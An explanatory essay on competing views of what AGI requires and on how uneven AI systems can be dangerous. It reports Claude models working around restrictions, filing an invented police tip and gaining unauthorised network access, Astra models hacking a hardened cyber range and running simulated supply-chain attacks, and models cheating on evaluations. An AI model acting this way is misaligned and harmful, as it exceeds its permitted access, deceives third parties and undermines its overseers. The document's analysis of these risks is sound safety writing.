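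The strongest objection to the scaling hypothesis is that companies did much more than scale. Larger training runs did little for scores on ARC-AGI-1 until models learned to reason at length before answering, and Jared Kaplan credits recent progress more to better algorithms than to bigger runs. Reinforcement learning is also a simple method that works better at larger scale, so defenders of the hypothesis can fairly count it as scaling. But if every successful new method counts as scaling, nothing could refute the hypothesis. A testable version would be that more of the methods used in late 2026 (pretraining, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and a harness that keeps notes) will be enough to reach general intelligence.

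### A missing ingredient

François Chollet's candidate is efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several refinements, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of *D* / (*P* + *E*)

*D* is how much a task differs from anything the system has encountered, *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with, and *E* is the relevant experience it needed. Suppose two programs start with no knowledge of a game and reach the same level of skill, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000. By this formula, the first is a hundred times as intelligent.

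Chollet was one of the strongest critics of language models, and complained in 2024 that excitement about them had set AGI back by five to ten years. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his predicted date for AGI earlier.

Astra's success doesn't show how it would score on Chollet's own formula. It needed fewer actions per game than people did, but it had already been trained on trillions of tokens and may have been trained on similar games. Human players also bring decades of experience and whatever abilities evolution gave them. There is no agreed way to count either kind of preparation, and OpenAI hasn't said what Astra was trained on.

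Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that neural networks need symbolic world models, which describe a situation with explicit labels and rules. A chess program, for instance, stores where each rook stands and one rule for how rooks move that applies to any rook on any square. Astra wrote itself notes of this kind while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating", but says the main unknown is how robust the ability is and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

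Supporters of scaling can also cite Astra as evidence for their view. If it is an ordinary network that learned to write symbolic notes because they helped it win, then Marcus was right that symbols matter, but engineers didn't have to build them in. Marcus complains that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra supports his view or theirs.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks the gap is mainly in learning after training. In an interview from Davos in January 2026, more than seven months before Astra, he said that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs (Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of long inputs, and better long-term planning. He wanted a model that changes as people use it, and said that nobody had solved this. But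 he was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI, and left open only whether they would be all of it.

Hassabis also has a very demanding standard for AGI. The system would need every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and would need to control a body as athletes do. He distinguished between proving a conjecture and coming up with an important one. Even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not meet his standard, because Riemann supplied the hypothesis. Kantrowitz objected that a machine with all those abilities would be superintelligent. Hassabis answered that a few people have had each ability, so the human brain is evidently capable of it.

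Supporters of current methods reply that a model could treat memory as a tool and get better at deciding what to write down and when to read it. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that good notes can help a lot within one game. But in *Continual-ARC*, a stored memory helped a model only with games it had met before, not with new ones, so the gap Hassabis described remained in that test.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that it is a fallacy to think narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She repeats a comparison that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, who likened the idea to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. In her view, machines still lack understanding, which lets a person apply a concept in a situation unlike any they have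 met before.

Mitchell tests for understanding by altering familiar problems. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?", then repeated them with the alphabet in a shuffled order. People did about as well, while the models did much worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models had trouble counting along an unfamiliar list, not with analogies, and that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles if it was allowed to run code. Those models are now old, and Astra has since mastered games with no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which is hard to explain if such systems can handle only slight variations on what they have read. Altering the problem is still a good test, though, because it can show whether a success depends on familiar details.

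Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, makes the most radical proposal. He thinks language models use the wrong kind of algorithm and will never become AGI, whatever anyone adds to them. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million copies of much the same small circuit. The cortex starts out more or less random, and nearly everything in it is learned. The genome is too small to hold a complicated design, and brains have not had long to evolve since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple way of learning that is far more powerful than anything in today's models. He guesses that a machine using it could learn from scratch to human level on roughly one gaming GPU.

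An obvious objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. In 2025 Byrnes answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and no proof, although a simple proof might exist. A mathematician working with a language model settled the hypothesis the next year. Byrnes's general point still holds, since an important discovery can take a long time to be made. But he also expected language models to help find the new algorithm only as a search engine or a software library would, and that now looks like an underestimate.

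Byrnes also argued that language models get nearly all their power from imitating people, so existing human knowledge limits them. In mathematics they have passed that limit, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof that no person has written. His case is stronger where answers can't be checked. Some of his readers objected that several rival network designs perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that data and scale limit them all. Another reader pointed out that those designs share the same general approach, so the approach could be the limit.

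### Many narrow services

All these proposals concern what a single system would need. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that nobody has to build a single general system, because a large collection of services could do the work instead, each handling a limited task such as translating a document or designing a circuit.

Drexler compares services covering the range of possible tasks to tiles covering a floor. Software converts a request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the service whose list is most similar, and sends the request there. If no service is close enough, another service develops a new one. To plan a wedding, for example, the system might use separate services for the budget, catering and seating, then develop one for a tradition that no existing service covers.

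Whether a collection of services counts as generally capable depends on how quickly the service that makes new services can handle an unfamiliar task. A collection that needs two years of engineering for each such task is only a long list of services. If it could add a service for any new task within an hour, users would have trouble telling it from a general system.

Byrnes's view of learning implies a criticism of this model. Suppose the unfamiliar task is running a restaurant. To develop a service for it, someone would have to collect thousands of emails and accounts from successful owners, or build a realistic restaurant simulator for reinforcement learning. That would be slow and expensive, and for some jobs the data doesn't exist. A person who opens a restaurant learns by running it, without that data or a simulator.

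Developments since 2019 have also gone against Drexler in one respect. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and companies now usually train one broad network first and then adapt it into specialists. This saves effort because training on one skill improves some others. GPT-6 Astra also beat models built specifically to control robots, which is further evidence against his view. Drexler's picture better fits the software around the models, since a harness may divide a job among many agents with limited roles, though these agents are often copies of one general model.

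### One skill that could supply the others

Drexler's service-making service would have to be good at AI research. Some people think this one skill could produce the others even without his collection of services. The basic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that did it better than people could design a still better machine. An AI that was bad at cooking and poetry could then design successors that were better at both. Current models have a head start because much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results.

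Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far this goes in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, invented facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score.

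The score on each test was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, so a method scored zero if there was any one test it didn't improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

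For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Even if both sides' ideas were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about 1. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage, so the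 agents had little to beat there.

A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance had no measurable benefit on these problems. In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on a test of behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a small example of the loop Good described, though it covers only the ten failures, as far as the test can detect them.

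### Choosing what to work on

The agents could get by with poor judgement because a bad idea wasted only half an hour. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured judgement directly by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Human researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised the scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

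The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose it 77 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about 10 percentage points, so even 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

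Human taste was not very consistent either. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and the filtering, so the 77 per cent figure applies to the clearest cases. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69 per cent right. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is far worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That would be a systematic difference in the model's criteria, which developers may be able to train away.

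Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with people. But a newer model doesn't necessarily have better judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, and calls this a "nightmare combination" when companies are automating AI research.

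*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on a related skill. Six models read the literature of four research fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that people went on to use. In blind comparisons with real papers, experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models' different choices were not a sign of originality.

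These studies are consistent if taste matters more when each test takes more time and hardware. Suppose one idea in 50 works, and an agent can't tell in advance which. If each test takes half an hour on a single GPU, the agent will need about 25 hours on average to find a good idea. If each test is a training run that occupies 100,000 chips for nine days, the same search takes more than a year. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in their own field, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

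Poor taste also limits how much the rest of the automation can achieve. If agents do 90 per cent of the work in AI research instantly, while people take as long as before over the other 10 per cent, research becomes ten times faster, and making the agents better at their share would not speed it up further. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that parts of alignment research are also hard for anyone to check, so the agents' results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then be wrongly confident that a new model was safe.

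### What to expect by the end of 2028

Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI was 5 to 10 years away, or 2031 at the earliest. Byrnes usually says 5 to 25 years. Most of the other predictions in the table are inferences from the positions, not forecasts by the people who hold them.

| Position | Prediction for the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More of today's methods is enough | weak spots shrink with each larger run, including those that no company trained for | training grows tenfold and the same weak spots remain |
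| Efficient learning is missing (Chollet) | each really new kind of task still needs fresh training | models do well on new kinds of test at the first attempt |
| Robust world models or understanding are missing (Marcus, Mitchell) | models excel where answers are checkable and stumble on open-ended or altered tasks | success carries over to open-ended work |
| Continual learning is missing (Hassabis) | models improve at a job by doing it only if someone invents a new method | a model with fixed parameters and good notes improves as a new employee does |
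| The algorithm is wrong (Byrnes) | no language model starts a company and builds it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help | one does |
| Services are enough (Drexler) | collections of specialists do most paid work better than one general model | general models beat the specialists in most fields |
| AI research supplies the rest | research speeds up first, and other weak spots then close quickly | agents do nearly all the work and progress barely speeds up |

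Rapid progress alone would fit several rows, so the order in which abilities improve matters more. If scale is enough, judgment about charts and skill at handling towels should improve alongside mathematics, without anyone solving them separately. If AI research is the decisive skill, both could stay poor for a year or two while research accelerates, and then improve suddenly. Better scores on tests like TASTE would be an early sign of this. A breakthrough in continual learning would support Hassabis's view, but also the last row if AI agents made it themselves.

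One test will be settled sooner, by the end of 2027. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by then. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten. Claude's 17 million lines of Lean, which are relevant to the proof task, came eleven weeks later.

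## Can an uneven system be dangerous before it is general?

When GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus did not think any AI could do even one of the ten tasks in his bet. Later tests showed that Astra could break into a hardened company network without human help. So a system can be capable of serious damage while people still disagree about whether it is anywhere near AGI.

### Which abilities does harm require?

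Yoshua Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written when GPT-4 was new, argues that an AI could be dangerous without being capable at everything. A virus has almost no intelligence, yet one could wipe out humanity. An AI that was good with language but useless at controlling robots could do great harm by manipulating people or paying them to act for it. Criminals might do a well-paid job without knowing that an AI had hired them. The skills that worry Bengio most include strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology. He also thinks the risk grows as an AI becomes more intelligent in more fields.

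Some invented scores show why an average can mislead:

| | Hacking | Long-term planning | Handling objects | Judging what people want | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | 95 | 80 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Even system | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If robbing a bank online takes a score of 75 in both hacking and planning, only the uneven system can do it. Raising its score for handling objects from 5 to 45 would lift its average to 60 but make it no better at robbing banks.

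Ability is only part of the risk. Bengio estimates the chance of catastrophe as

*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D))

Claim A is that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build an AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Claim B is that someone deliberately orders such an AI to do something catastrophic, C is that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D is that existing defences hold anyway. If each claim has a probability of 0.5, the chance that A is true, at least one of B and C is true, and D is false is about 19 per cent. Raising the probability of D to 0.9 cuts this to about 4 per cent. One could replace A with a narrower ability, such as breaking into most company networks, but the other three probabilities would then need new estimates.

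Morris and colleagues add that a system's risks depend on its combination of strengths and weaknesses. A model that is very persuasive but often gets facts wrong poses a different risk from one that is good at hacking and easy to persuade to break its safety rules. They use the term "Golem Problem" for a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field but too little common sense to use it safely. Such a system might pursue its given goal without foreseeing the consequences. Their argument is theoretical, and they call for research on how unevenness relates to actual harm.

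### Breaking into a hardened network

The best evidence of a dangerous peak comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for models to find.

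| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

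The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real team might well notice an intruder who needed 15 hours. Twelve successes in twelve runs also don't rule out occasional failure, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed every time in about one set of twelve runs in twenty. More importantly, all the runs used the same network, so they can't show how many other networks the models could break into.

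Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in one of the company's tests, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the hardest group, Elite. Sol had solved only 14 to 17 per cent in the three lower groups. Astra's hacking ability is itself uneven, and Irregular's difficulty ratings don't quite match the model's success rates.

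The fact that the safeguards were disabled offers limited reassurance, because people who download an open model can try to remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. With the same delay, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. However, AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

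Neither Astra model is narrow in the way KataGo is, since breaking into Zero Energy took programming, planning and many hours of experiment. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking ability increasingly emerges from general progress in programming and autonomy, without explicit training. The test therefore shows that a broad but uneven system can be dangerous, but not that a system trained only to hack would do as well.

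### Acting without asking whether to act

An uneven system can cause harm without using its strongest abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting round restrictions on data, evading limits on their own browsing tool, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

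In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Most people would know without being told not to send the police an invented witness statement.

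The site's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic says most of the actions in its report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It considers their real-world impact minimal.

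The same habit is more serious in a model that can hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe. Only a small share of those records showed signs of internet access, so the search can't show how often Claude would behave this way if it had the chance.

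It isn't clear how far these incidents reflect a missing ability. Morris and colleagues' golem does harm because it doesn't understand its situation, and a Claude model that believed it was in a simulation fits that description. But Anthropic also blames "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company was discussing three of the four cases and a separate incident at AISI, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

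A more capable model should misunderstand its situation less often, but it won't necessarily be less willing to do harm. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is only one kind of simulated behaviour, but it suggests that judgement doesn't reliably improve with skill.

### When a weakness protects people

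Weaknesses can also prevent harm. Morris and colleagues argue that a very uneven AI may need people's help to carry out a plan that spans many fields. It would then be less likely to escape human control than an AI with the same strengths and no weaknesses. The uneven system in the table could not make a weapon that required delicate laboratory work, because it scores only 5 for handling objects.

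But a human accomplice could do the laboratory work, perhaps without knowing that the employer was an AI. A weakness in an AI's abilities therefore gives better protection against the AI acting alone than against a person using it to do harm.

Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic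 could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

Such limits are reassuring only while they last. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network, and AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, had never succeeded, so the weakness disappeared within one generation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose almost as abruptly.

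Risk assessments are hard to keep current at that pace. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of this length's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In six months, the length would multiply by about 2.4 at the newer rate, compared with 1.7 at the older one. Some models have since exceeded the faster trend.

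Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". METR published its verdict on the July models on 20 October, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed about three weeks later. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety has to rest on safeguards and alignment, the parts Jurkovic and colleagues found least convincing.

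### What should trigger precautions?

A company that waits until a model counts as AGI before taking its strictest precautions could act too late. GPT-6.2 Astra could already break into Zero Energy in the same month that its office work fell short of Epoch AI's standard. People also disagree about what would count as AGI. Relying on a single score could also miss dangerous abilities. *A Definition of AGI* does not include hacking among its ten abilities, and the jaggedness index measures how uneven a model is, but not whether its strongest abilities are dangerous.

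AI companies therefore set thresholds for separate abilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI regards its results as support for the Critical rating of both Astra models. The results bear more on the second condition, because Zero Energy is a simulation and the first condition concerns real-world systems.

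A threshold like this can trigger precautions before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. Before its release, Astra did well enough on early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI therefore expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls, without first having to settle whether Astra was generally intelligent.

Separate thresholds work only for abilities that someone has thought to test. Filling in a police form crosses no threshold, because almost any recent model can do it. Thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. Suppose a company takes precautions when a model scores 80 for persuasion or 80 for hacking. A model that scores 75 for both triggers no precautions, yet it might be able to trick an employee into revealing a password and then do a lot of damage with it. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about catastrophic attacks, which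 usually need reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge together.

Tests can also become too easy to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests reveal little more. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says these models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous report. The revision may be an improvement, but a company has a conflict of interest when it both sets a threshold and judges whether its own model has crossed it.

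Even a good test can give the wrong result. AISI found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation, so a test that allows too little can miss a dangerous ability. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's general level as well as its peaks, because a higher level makes new peaks more likely. AISI's view that hacking ability emerges from general progress supports this. A company could then use an overall score to decide when to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities, even if the score is a poor guide to which precautions the company needs.

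Some precautions don't depend on measuring ability. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like the false tip. This protects outside websites from the models being evaluated, whatever those models are good or bad at.
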